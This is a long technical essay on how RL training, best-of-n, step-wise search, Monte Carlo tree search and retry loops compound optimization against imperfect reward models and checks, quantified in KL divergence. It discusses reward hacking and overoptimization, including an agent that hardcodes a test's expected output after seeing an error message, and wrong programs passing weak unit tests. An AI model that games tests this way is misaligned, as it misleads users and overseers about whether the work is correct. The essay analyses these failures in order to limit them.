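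Both systems gain 2.17 in quality, but the first is 9.9 nats from the reference and the second is 7.5. The first has raised one set of errors by 2.17, while the second has raised two sets by 1 and 1.17. The second system is safer if extreme errors do most of the harm. This advantage shrinks as the two sets of errors become more alike, which is likely when both reward models learned from the same comparisons.

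### Experiments that combine training and search

WebGPT was an early direct test of combining reinforcement learning with selection. Reinforcement learning alone had a win rate of 58%, and best-of-64 alone had a win rate of 68%. If the two gains had added on the reward scale Nakano and colleagues used, where a one-point advantage corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, the combination would have won about 75% of the time. Instead, reinforcement learning brought no clear benefit when combined with best-of-64.

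The two proposed explanations for why training and selection combined weakly are a shared reward model and a loss of variety. If errors in the shared reward model were the main cause, the combined system would have kept gaining proxy reward while human preference stalled, and it would have moved far from the reference. If lost variety were the main cause, even the proxy reward would have risen little. The experiment compared human preferences, which cannot distinguish these causes.

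Other features of the experiment favoured selection. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from the imitation model and its best-of-n versions, so it may have been less reliable on answers from the reinforcement learning model. Browsing was also unpredictable, and a system with 64 attempts could visit many more websites and evaluate the results afterwards. The result may therefore be less typical of tasks without browsing.

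Later systems have gained more from the combination. Chakraborty and colleagues applied their token-by-token steering to models already trained on preference data. GPT-4 judged the steered answers at least as good as those of the trained model alone in 70% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the setup. These figures include ties, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) reports a clearer gain in robotics. Two rounds of training raised the policy's success rate from 13.3% to 20.0% and then to 46.7%. Guiding the policy at test time with a learned estimate of each action's value improved success at every stage. With the first-round policy held fixed, a better value estimate raised the guided success rate from 40.0% to 66.7%, the same 26.7-point gain as the second round of policy training. The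 score was success at the task itself, so the gain cannot be an artifact of a flawed reward model.

None of these experiments tests the composition formula. Gao and colleagues measured reinforcement learning and best-of-n separately, each from the same initial policy. No one seems to have published an experiment that varies β and n together and tracks true reward, so the table of β and n above remains untested.

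### Training leaves less variety to select from

In the worked example, training raises the scores without narrowing their spread. Reinforcement learning often narrows the spread, which is the main reason to expect training and selection to compound less in practice. If training had also reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 0.3, best-of-64 would raise the mean by 0.7 instead of 2.34, and the whole system would be about 5.2 nats from the reference instead of 9.9.

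Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, measured the effect on programming problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded it for the share of tests that its programs passed. They then compared the chance of solving a problem in one attempt with the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds:

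| Test set | Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| CodeContests | 128 | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 21.1% | 26.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 128 | 51.0% | 49.3% |

Training improved results for a user who takes a single answer, but slightly worsened them for a user who can draw 128 answers and recognize a correct one. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, also fell toward zero. Bagirov and colleagues conclude that training made some correct but already rare solutions almost impossible to sample. They propose training the model directly to maximize the score of the best of several samples.

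The same loss occurs in training on human preferences. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that response entropy fell continuously during training at ByteDance. Reinforcement learning did only about as well as drawing five answers from the original fine-tuned model and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest. Best-of-5 selection has a KL divergence of at most 0.81 nats from the original model, so a long training run can improve answers no more than a very small amount of selection does.

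*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can raise the average reward while making the best answers harder to find. The paper measures a policy's coverage by C, the average number of samples needed to draw an optimal answer. Best-of-n fails to return an optimal answer with probability at most C/n. The paper constructs a problem in which the base model needs at most six samples on average. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, steadily improves the average reward on this problem, but for a long stretch of training it makes the optimal answer exponentially rare.

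A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent this collapse. The penalty must be weak for the policy to improve much, and a weak penalty also lets the probability of the best answer fall far. The example is a worst case built for a proof, but the coding experiment showed a similar pattern, with average performance rising while the chance of finding a rare solution fell.

Lost variety is not a reliable safety margin. It limits how much selection can improve the results, but it does not undo any harm training has already done. If training has concentrated the policy on answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model, all 64 candidates may exploit it, and even an excellent selector will have nothing better to choose. Methods that restore variety also make later selection more powerful, so a team that adopts one should measure the combined system again.

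### Resetting the reference between training rounds

Optimization can also compound within training when developers train in several rounds and measure each round's KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. The usual reason for doing this, given in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), is that the KL term can come to dominate the objective as training continues, so the policy almost stops changing. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy lets the policy improve again.

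Each time the reference is reset to the current policy, training can shift the policy toward high reward by the full amount again. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that after t ideal rounds, the policy is the base model weighted by exp(t · r/β), which is the same as a single round with a penalty of β/t. In the normal example with β = 0.5, every round ends 2 nats from its own reference, so the penalty looks equally strict each time. But after four rounds, the policy is 32 nats from the base model, four times the sum of the individual rounds' divergences. If the deployed system then uses best-of-64 on the same reward, the divergence from the base model rises to about 54 nats.

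With enough resets, the KL penalty does not limit the final policy at any strength β, because the gap between the policy's average reward and the highest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Huang, Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because their theory treats the reward as the true goal, and strong penalties keep each round stable and preserve coverage. If the reward is only a proxy, repeated resets lead to the full maximization that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

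Caps on the density ratio, which limit how much more likely an answer can become, multiply over successive rounds. For one algorithm, the analysis guarantees that no answer becomes more than e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely within a round. Over two rounds, that limit rises to about 9 million times.

*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of reference. A fixed reference keeps the policy from moving too far from a known distribution, while using the previous policy as the reference limits only the size of each update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that refreshing the reference weakens the anchor to the base model. If the anchor is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, the guide favors keeping the reference fixed and either strengthening the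 penalty or stopping earlier.

Resets work better in experiments than the ideal formula suggests. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also derive the equivalence between i rounds and a penalty of β/i, then test whether weakening the penalty works as well as resets. On a summarization task, with a larger reward model in place of human judges, a 1-billion-parameter model won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries when trained with resets, and 62.2% when trained with a fixed reference policy. For this model, no fixed β matched the true reward that resets achieved.

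Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. When they continued each round after the reward had levelled off, the policy settled in regions where small changes to its parameters barely affected the reward, and the reward model was more accurate there. But resets made no real difference for one of the four models on the summarization task, and on a second dataset they did worse than an ordinary KL penalty for two of three model sizes. Resets can therefore improve true reward, but a small divergence in each round does not show that the policy is still close to the original model.

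*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied a related procedure in which each round also collects new preferences and retrains the reward model. Over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, overoptimization decreased as the reward models improved but never disappeared. The most reliable approach restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round and trained the reward model on all the preferences collected so far.

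Continuing from the latest policy was much less reliable. Each round began further from the original model, the variety of outputs fell, and policies that had overoptimized early rarely recovered. In one configuration, the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, while restarting from the original model with the same data strategy improved results in every round. Restarting gives up some possible gains from continued optimization, but it prevents the tilts from accumulating and still gives each new policy the benefit of a better reward model.

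## Tree search and selection at every step

A deployed system can also select at each step of an answer. It draws a few candidates for the first step, keeps the best one, draws a few continuations of it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Each choice departs only slightly from the trained policy, but the departures accumulate over the answer, as they do over rounds of training when developers keep resetting the reference policy.

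### Selecting once and selecting at every step

Suppose an answer has 20 steps. At each step, the system draws four candidates from the policy, given the steps it has already kept, and keeps the one with the highest score. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log-ratio between the system and the policy is a sum with one term per step:

log(π_sys(y) / π(y)) = Σ log(π_sys(step t | earlier steps) / π(step t | earlier steps)).

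Averaging both sides over the answers the system returns shows that the divergence of the whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at its steps, which is the chain rule for KL divergence. One best-of-4 choice adds log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats, so 20 of them add 12.7 nats. A system that draws 80 whole answers and keeps the best one also scores 80 candidates, but its divergence is only 3.4 nats.

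| Procedure | Candidates scored | Text generated, in whole answers | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible increase in an answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 whole answers | 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 4 times |
| Best of 80 whole answers | 80 | 80 | 3.4 | 80 times |
| Best of 4 at each of 20 steps | 80 | 4 | 12.7 | about 1.1 trillion times |

The step-wise system generates only as much text as best-of-4, because each of its candidates is a twentieth of an answer. Compute is therefore a poor guide to how far a search has moved from the policy. Choosing among 4 whole answers can make any single output at most 4 times as likely, which kept that method fairly safe against rare events. Choosing among 4 candidates at each of 20 steps raises the limit to 4^20, about a trillion, which is too high to give much protection.

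The figure of 12.7 nats holds if every answer has exactly 20 steps, the system draws candidates independently at each step, and no two candidates at a step are identical or tied in score. Beirami and colleagues prove that, in general, the divergence is at most the average number of steps times [log n − (n − 1)/n], whatever score the system uses for unfinished answers. The bound is loosest for very short steps. If each step is a single token, the four candidates will often be the same token, and choosing among them then changes nothing.

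Most of the extra divergence contributes to a higher score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a model in which an answer's score is the sum of independent scores for its parts. In a long answer, good and bad parts mostly cancel out, so whole answers score much alike, and the number of draws best-of-n needs for the same gain per part grows exponentially with length. If each step's score has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, best-of-4 at each of 20 steps raises the total by about 20.6, while best-of-80 over whole answers raises it by about 10.9. Whole-answer selection would need roughly 300,000 draws to match the step-wise gain. By Mroueh's bound, any policy that gains 20.6 must diverge by at least 10.6 nats, so at most 2.1 of the step-wise system's 12.7 nats are unnecessary for that gain.

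The difference comes from best-of-n sampling. An exact exponential tilt, with its strength suitably scaled, gives the same trade-off between reward and divergence whether a system applies it to whole answers or to one part at a time.

Language models show the same pattern. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which introduced selection by blocks of tokens, matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives upper bounds on the divergence of a system that selects after every 16 tokens:

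| Candidates per block | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 |

These bounds imply about 15 blocks per answer. Choosing once among 16 whole answers would add at most 1.8 nats. Going from 4 to 16 candidates per block tripled the bound and raised the reward by about a third.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

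A system that keeps the best-looking candidate at each step cannot go back if that step leads nowhere. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead before it commits. It builds a tree of possible continuations and records three numbers for each possible action, such as a move in a game or the next token in a sentence:

- The **prior**, π(a), is the probability that the policy gives to the action.
- The **value estimate**, Q(a), is the average result so far of the continuations that begin with the action.
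- The **visit count**, n(a), is the number of times the search has tried the action.

The search runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where N is the total number of visits to the position and c is a constant that the designer sets. The second term favours actions that the policy considers likely and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, and a neural network estimates its value. The search then updates the value estimates and visit counts along the path back to the start. Once the simulations run out, the system usually takes the most visited action, or samples an action in proportion to the visits, and begins a new search from the resulting position.

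A small example in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) shows what looking ahead adds. A player can go left and score 1, or go right and face a second choice between −3 and 2. A policy that chooses at random would average −0.5 after going right, so left looks better. With 1,003 simulations, the paper's variant of tree search takes into account that the player can choose the 2 later, and it puts 98.4% of the probability on going right.

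The value of an early action thus depends on the later choices that the search predicts. This makes the method strong, but it also spreads errors. If the value network overrates a position deep in the tree, the search will favor actions that lead to it, even from many moves away.

### Why more simulations loosen the hold of the prior

The rule for choosing actions looks unrelated to a KL penalty. DeepMind researchers designed it by hand for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that mastered several board games. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a penalized optimization problem at every position. If y(a) is the share of visits that each action receives, the search approximately maximizes

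Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ_N · KL(π ‖ y), with λ_N = c · √N / (A + N),

where A is the number of available actions. Each simulation takes the action whose extra visit would raise this objective fastest, so the visit shares gradually approach the optimum. If the optimum stayed fixed during the search, no share would differ from it by more than (A − 1)/(A + N).

For large N, the multiplier λ_N is close to c/√N. Four times as many simulations therefore halve the penalty for departing from the prior. The exact optimum is

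y(a) = λ_N · π(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the constant that makes the shares sum to one.

Suppose the policy gives 99% of its probability to a familiar action and 1% to an unusual one, and the search estimates that the unusual action is worth 0.2 more. With c = 1 and the approximation c/√N, the formula gives these results:

| Simulations | Multiplier | Share of the unusual action | Share if the KL term ran in the training direction |
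|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 51% | 7% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 75% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 95% | almost 100% |

The policy and the value estimates are the same in every row. Raising the simulation budget from 25 to 400 turns an action the system seldom takes into its usual choice. If the value estimate is wrong by 0.2, the same increase makes a rare mistake common.

The last column shows the effect of the direction of the KL term. RL training normally penalizes KL(y ‖ π), which averages over the new policy y and heavily penalizes actions that are unlikely under the reference policy π. Tree search uses KL(π ‖ y), which averages over π and mainly penalizes large drops in the probability of familiar actions. Raising the unusual action from 1% to 51% incurs a penalty of 1.66 nats in the training direction but only 0.66 in the tree-search direction. The implicit penalty in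 tree search therefore protects less against unfamiliar actions at moderate budgets.

It instead sets a floor on each action's probability. If the value estimates of the available actions differ by at most R, the optimum leaves every action with at least λ_N/(λ_N + R) of its prior probability. A quantilizer caps how far an action's probability can rise above its prior, but it can still reduce the probability of familiar actions to zero. The floor has no effect on a system that always takes the most visited action.

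A designer can keep the multiplier roughly constant by raising c in proportion to √N. That holds the penalty steady at the root of the tree, but a larger search still goes deeper and can reach positions that the value network overrates. The divergences from successive searches also add up over a game or an answer, by the chain rule.

A search can also compute the optimum directly from the value estimates instead of relying on visit counts, as Grill and colleagues did to improve performance. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, their version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, and the two were comparable at about 24. The direct calculation also makes the search easier to control, because the strength of the penalty becomes an explicit setting that need not depend on the number of simulations.

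### Tree search on a language model trained with a KL penalty

Tree search can raise a language model's reward without changing its weights (*Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, 2023). In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) applied tree search to models already trained by RL with a KL penalty. PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the eventual reward of unfinished text. Developers usually discard the value model after training, but it is well suited to guiding a search.

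One task was to continue a negative piece of text in a positive tone. The trained policy, based on GPT-2 large, succeeded 52% of the time. Tree search with 50 simulations per token raised this to 87%. Choosing the best of 50 complete continuations with the value model brought no improvement, while choosing with the reward classifier raised the success rate to 72%. Tree search also improved a model trained with four times more RL steps, from 76% to 96%.

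More simulations raised the success rate but made the text less fluent. Liu and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model finds the text less predictable:

| Simulations per token | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 79% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 83% | 3.1 |
| 50 | 87% | 3.4 |

Some of the rise in perplexity reflects greater variety, because a search with one simulation produces nearly the same text every time. The number of options considered at each token also rose with the number of simulations. Even at 50 simulations, perplexity was slightly lower than for ordinary sampling from the trained policy.

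Human judges noticed losses that this measure missed. When the goal was a negative tone, which the search's value model measured, they found the searched text more negative in 47% of comparisons and the ordinary text more negative in 29%. But they preferred the ordinary text for fluency, by 44% to 34%, and for staying on topic, by 50% to 30%, and the value model measured neither of these qualities.

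### When search falls behind plain sampling

A step-wise selector has to evaluate unfinished work, and one error can eliminate every path to the right answer. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured the effect of such errors. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

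Yu and colleagues tested two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer, while a process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. At each step, the search generated eight continuations of each of b partial solutions and kept the b that the verifier scored highest. They compared the b finished solutions with b independent samples from the same model on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions was correct.

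With a single finished solution, search guided by the process verifier beat plain sampling on GSM8K by more than 20 percentage points. With 16 solutions it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions. Search guided by the outcome verifier trailed by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH. Search had the advantage of more compute in this comparison, since it generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept.

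Coverage still grew with the number of solutions under search, but more slowly than under plain sampling, so these deficits are not overoptimization in the strict sense. The result of a second experiment was closer to overoptimization. When Yu and colleagues kept eight paths and increased only the number of candidates per step, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

To find the cause, they took the candidates from searches that had failed with the outcome verifier and completed each one several times to see whether it could still lead to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had produced at least one viable candidate at a step where the verifier ranked all the viable ones too low to be kept. In the rest, the model had produced no viable candidate at some step. Larger sets of candidates contained a viable path for more problems, but the verifier often failed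 to select it. Plain sampling avoids this kind of failure because it discards nothing before the end.

The verifier made most of its fatal mistakes when there were few viable paths, which is when a search would be most useful. With DeepSeekMath and the outcome verifier, the deficit at 32 solutions was 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 on the hardest. On the hardest problems, it grew to 33 points when neither the model nor the verifier had trained on problems of that level.

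Yu and colleagues relied less on the verifier by sampling paths at random, with probabilities that rose with the verifier's score, instead of always keeping the top-ranked paths. This raised the share of selection stages that kept a viable path by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the problems and the amount of randomness. On the harder problem sets, strong randomness, close to ignoring the scores, worked better than weak randomness.

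Coverage matters most when a reliable check can identify the correct solution, as in formal proofs. Without such a check, a system that returns one answer must still choose among its finished solutions, so its accuracy may be well below its coverage. The size of the effect may also be specific to these verifiers. They were no larger than the models they guided, and the process verifier learned from noisy labels.

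### Holding the search to an anchor

Random selection weakens the influence of every score equally, but penalizing distance from a trusted policy lets the search follow large differences in value while mostly ignoring small ones. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used this method to build game-playing agents that were strong but still played like people.

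In chess and Go, they used ordinary MCTS with a model trained to imitate human players as the prior. They ran 50 simulations per move and varied the constant c. A higher c keeps the search closer to the imitation model. The table gives the percentage of human moves each system predicted correctly, with a chess model trained on games by players rated 1900 to 1999 and a Go model trained on professional games.

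| Setting | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model without search | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Moderate search made the systems more human-like, probably because strong players also plan ahead and the imitation models capture this poorly. Weakening the anchor further then made the systems less accurate at predicting human moves, just as true reward falls past its peak. With well-chosen settings, the systems with search won more than 85% of games against the imitation models and predicted human moves at least as well. In these games, the anchor kept the behaviour recognizably human and reduced playing strength only slightly.

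Ordinary MCTS does not work for games in which players move simultaneously. For these, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, which gives each player the objective

expected reward under y − λ · KL(y ‖ τ),

where τ is the anchor and y is the player's policy. The algorithm repeatedly plays out the current turn and updates the estimated reward Q of each action. After many iterations, its policy approaches the anchor tilted by exp(Q(a)/λ), the same form as the ideal solution of KL-penalized training. The important difference from MCTS is that λ stays fixed as the number of iterations grows. Additional compute improves the estimates without loosening the anchor.

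Jacob and colleagues also prove that in the long run the average policy's divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the reward. If D is 1, the bound is 10 nats per move at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 at λ = 0.001. This is too loose to set a useful limit, so a designer would have to measure the actual divergence.

They tested piKL on Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conquest, in a version where players cannot talk. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that model. At λ = 0.001, it beat unanchored search by about 5% in score and about 6% in accuracy. The lightly anchored agent also had the highest average score in games among eight different agents, at 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best unanchored search and 7.9% for imitation alone. Diplomacy rewards cooperation,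 so an agent gains from playing in ways that others understand.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the human anchor during both training and play. Starting self-play from an imitation model was not enough, because training still drifted away from conventions that worked with people. They also replaced the single λ with a range of values, to represent players who stick more or less closely to human habits. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, had the highest average scores among players with more than two games.

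Diplodocus assumed that other players might have a high λ but used a low one for its own moves, so its anchor helped more with predicting people than with restraining the agent. To restrain a system, a designer has to apply the strong penalty to the system's own choices, and should expect to lose more performance than the Diplomacy results suggest.

### The trained policy or the original reference as anchor

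In these games, the anchor was a model of human play. For a language model trained with RL, the anchor could be either the trained policy or the reference policy from which training began. Standard tree search uses the trained policy as its prior, so its implicit penalty excludes how far training has already moved the policy from the reference.

Suppose that the search uses the training reward and reaches the exact optimum for a penalty of strength λ in the training direction. If it is anchored to the trained policy, it produces the reference weighted by exp(r/β + r/λ), because successive tilts add. With the reference as anchor, it produces the reference weighted by exp(r/λ), and β drops out. In the normal example from the previous section, with β = 0.5, training alone leaves the policy 2 nats from the reference. The total divergence after search is then:

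| Search penalty λ | Anchored to the trained policy | Anchored to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 nats | 0.5 nats |
| 0.5 | 8 nats | 2 nats |
| 0.25 | 18 nats | 8 nats |

When the search is anchored to the reference, λ controls how far training and search together move the system from it. If λ equals β, the search has the same target distribution as training, so it can correct where training fell short of that target but does not optimize further. A larger λ moves the target closer to the reference. Because the candidates still come from the trained policy, the search has to favour those that are more likely under the reference relative to the trained policy. It cannot recover an answer that training has made too rare to sample.

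Liu and colleagues came close to this arrangement. Their search subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from the value of each token, with the same β as in training, where π is the trained policy and π_ref the original reference. In terms of the composition formula, this penalizes the part of the total divergence that comes from training, including the cross term. Only the prior in the tree limits the distance between the search and the trained policy, and its influence weakens as the number of simulations grows.

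Even this partial penalty requires the reference model and the final value of β, and developers often lose this information. Some training programs, for example, adjust β as they run and do not save it. Liu and colleagues offer a version without the penalty for such cases but warn that it carries a greater risk of reward hacking. They had to use it in their own chatbot experiment because training had rescaled the rewards and adjusted β. Human judges still preferred the results of search slightly more often. A team that plans to search with a trained model should save the reference model, the value model, β and any constants used to rescale the reward.

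More recent work by Frankston and Howard makes a fixed anchor easier to build. Their method computes the penalized optimum directly at every position in the tree, instead of approximating it through visit counts. They keep the multiplier C/√N, so their anchor still loosens with more simulations. But a designer could replace the multiplier with a constant, and the prior in the penalty with the original reference, without changing the rest of the calculation. Frankston and Howard tested the method only on Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello.

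The original reference is not always the safer anchor. If RL taught a model to refuse dangerous requests that the reference would have answered, a penalty for departing from the reference counts against those refusals. A selector that scores only helpfulness would then favour the answers that training had suppressed. Anchoring to the reference avoids this only if the reference already refuses such requests or the selector's score also counts the harm.

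## Repeated attempts until a check passes

Many deployed systems retry until an attempt passes a check, rather than ranking candidates. For example, a coding agent may write new programs until one passes the unit tests. If each attempt is a fresh draw from the trained policy, the system's departure from that policy has a limit that depends on the check, no matter how many attempts it makes.

### The policy conditioned on passing

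Let Z be the acceptance rate, meaning the share of the trained policy's answers to a prompt that pass the check. A passing answer y arrives on attempt t, after t − 1 rejections, with probability (1 − Z)^(t−1) · π(y). Summing over all t gives

π_sys(y) = π(y) / Z if y passes, and 0 if it fails.

Sampling until an answer passes the check produces the trained policy conditioned on acceptance. Each passing answer becomes 1/Z times as likely, where Z is the probability that a single attempt passes. The log-ratio is therefore the same for every passing answer, and the KL divergence from the trained policy is log(1/Z). *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) proves this and shows that no other distribution that always passes the check is closer to the trained policy.

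With an acceptance rate Z of 5%, the divergence is 3.0 nats and the system needs 20 attempts on average. The average number of attempts is 1/Z, so it grows exponentially with the divergence, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out.

Real systems limit the number of attempts. If a system returns its last attempt after k failures, it is equivalent to best-of-k with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. At an acceptance rate of 5%, the divergence from the policy is 0.6 nats with a limit of 10 attempts and 2.7 nats with a limit of 64, and it approaches 3.0 nats as the limit grows. If the system returns nothing after k failures, the divergence of the answers it does return is 3.0 nats for any k.

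Retrying until a pass is therefore a form of quantilizing, with the trained policy as the base distribution and the acceptance rate Z as q. The quantilizer's bound applies, so expected harm is at most 1/Z times that of the trained policy. But nobody chooses this q, and it varies with the prompt. The same retry loop might accept 50% of outputs on an easy prompt and 0.1% on a hard one, which would allow expected harm to grow by a factor of up to 2 on the first and up to 1,000 on the second.

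A designer can limit the factor by setting a minimum acceptance rate. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) proves that a filter with an acceptance rate of at least ε adds at most log(1/ε) nats to a language model's loss on a document, or 4.6 nats for a minimum of 1%. A limit of k tries also helps, because no answer can then reach the user more than k times as often as in a single draw, which is the same cap as in best-of-k.

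The strength of the KL penalty in training, β, may not affect the final answers. Suppose that RL rewarded the model for passing this same check, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and reached the ideal solution. Training then multiplied the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities are the same as under the reference policy. Retrying until an answer passes therefore gives the reference policy conditioned on passing, for every value of β. If the reference passes 5% of the time, the whole system is 3.0 nats from the reference, and a weaker penalty only reduces the number of attempts needed. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove the related result that as β goes to zero, the ideal trained policy itself approaches the distribution that retrying produces, so in this case a retry loop has the same effect as removing the penalty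 from training.

These results assume independent attempts, but many agents see the error messages from their earlier failures. Each new attempt comes from a different distribution, so neither 1/Z nor k caps the result. If an error message reveals that a test expected the output 42, the model may write a program that just returns 42, which it would almost never have written from the original prompt. A team that feeds errors back has to measure the departure on the actual sequence of attempts.

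### The arithmetic of false passes

A check can accept wrong answers. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right, τ the share of right answers that pass, and f the share of wrong answers that pass. The share of accepted answers that are right, called the precision, is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

Take a check that accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones:

| How often one attempt is right | Average attempts until a pass | KL divergence (nats) | Accepted answers that are right |
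|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.7 | 98% |
| 5% | 15 | 2.7 | 71% |
| 1% | 34 | 3.5 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 48 | 3.9 | 4.5% |

As the task gets harder, right answers become rare while false passes stay about as common. Harder tasks therefore get more selection, and a larger share of their accepted answers are wrong. The divergence levels off at log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, where almost every accepted answer is wrong.

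Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, doesn't depend on how many attempts the system may make. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the chance of returning a right answer is the precision multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. On a task that the model gets right 0.1% of the time, a single attempt produces an accepted wrong answer about 2% of the time. With a limit of 64 attempts, the system returns a wrong answer about 71% of the time and a right one 3.4% of the time.

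Retries also tend to go to the hardest tasks, where they help least. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On those 44, it uses up every retry or ends with a false pass.

In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) tested reward models as checks on answers to hard problems from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A problem counted as hard if an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved it less than 30% of the time, and the system had an average of two attempts per problem. It correctly solved 0.3% to 1.0% of the problems and accepted wrong answers on 1.6% to 7.9%. Bae argues that when attempts are limited and some problems are hopeless, a system should make few or no attempts at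 the hopeless ones. A survey of 221 papers on allocating compute found at least 13 with methods that give the most compute to the hardest inputs.

An obvious remedy is to make the check stricter. If the check is a threshold on a score, raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rate, and each halving of that rate adds 0.69 nats of optimization. Whether precision improves depends on how many wrong answers get the very highest scores, and results at a lenient threshold provide almost no information about this. Dorner and colleagues prove that, given the same results at lenient thresholds, precision could stop improving or eventually become perfect as the threshold rises. A team should therefore measure precision at the threshold it will use.

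How much retrying helps also depends on which model does the checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 language models as both solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. When solvers could try up to ten times, accuracy improved by about as much as the checker's precision predicted. Models gained least from checking their own answers. Better solvers were more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to pass them from other families. A model from another family is therefore usually the better checker, and a team can estimate its precision from one round of labelled verdicts before building a retry loop.

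### The resampling studies of 2024 and 2026

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) brought wide discussion of how false passes limit retrying. It used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests served as the check, and a much larger set of tests decided whether a program was really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. In one false pass, a program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

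The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For several weaker models, programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. No number of retries could close that gap, because retrying until a program passes cannot raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct. The models are old now, but this limit applies to any model with an imperfect check. The limit depends on the tests, and much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

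Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

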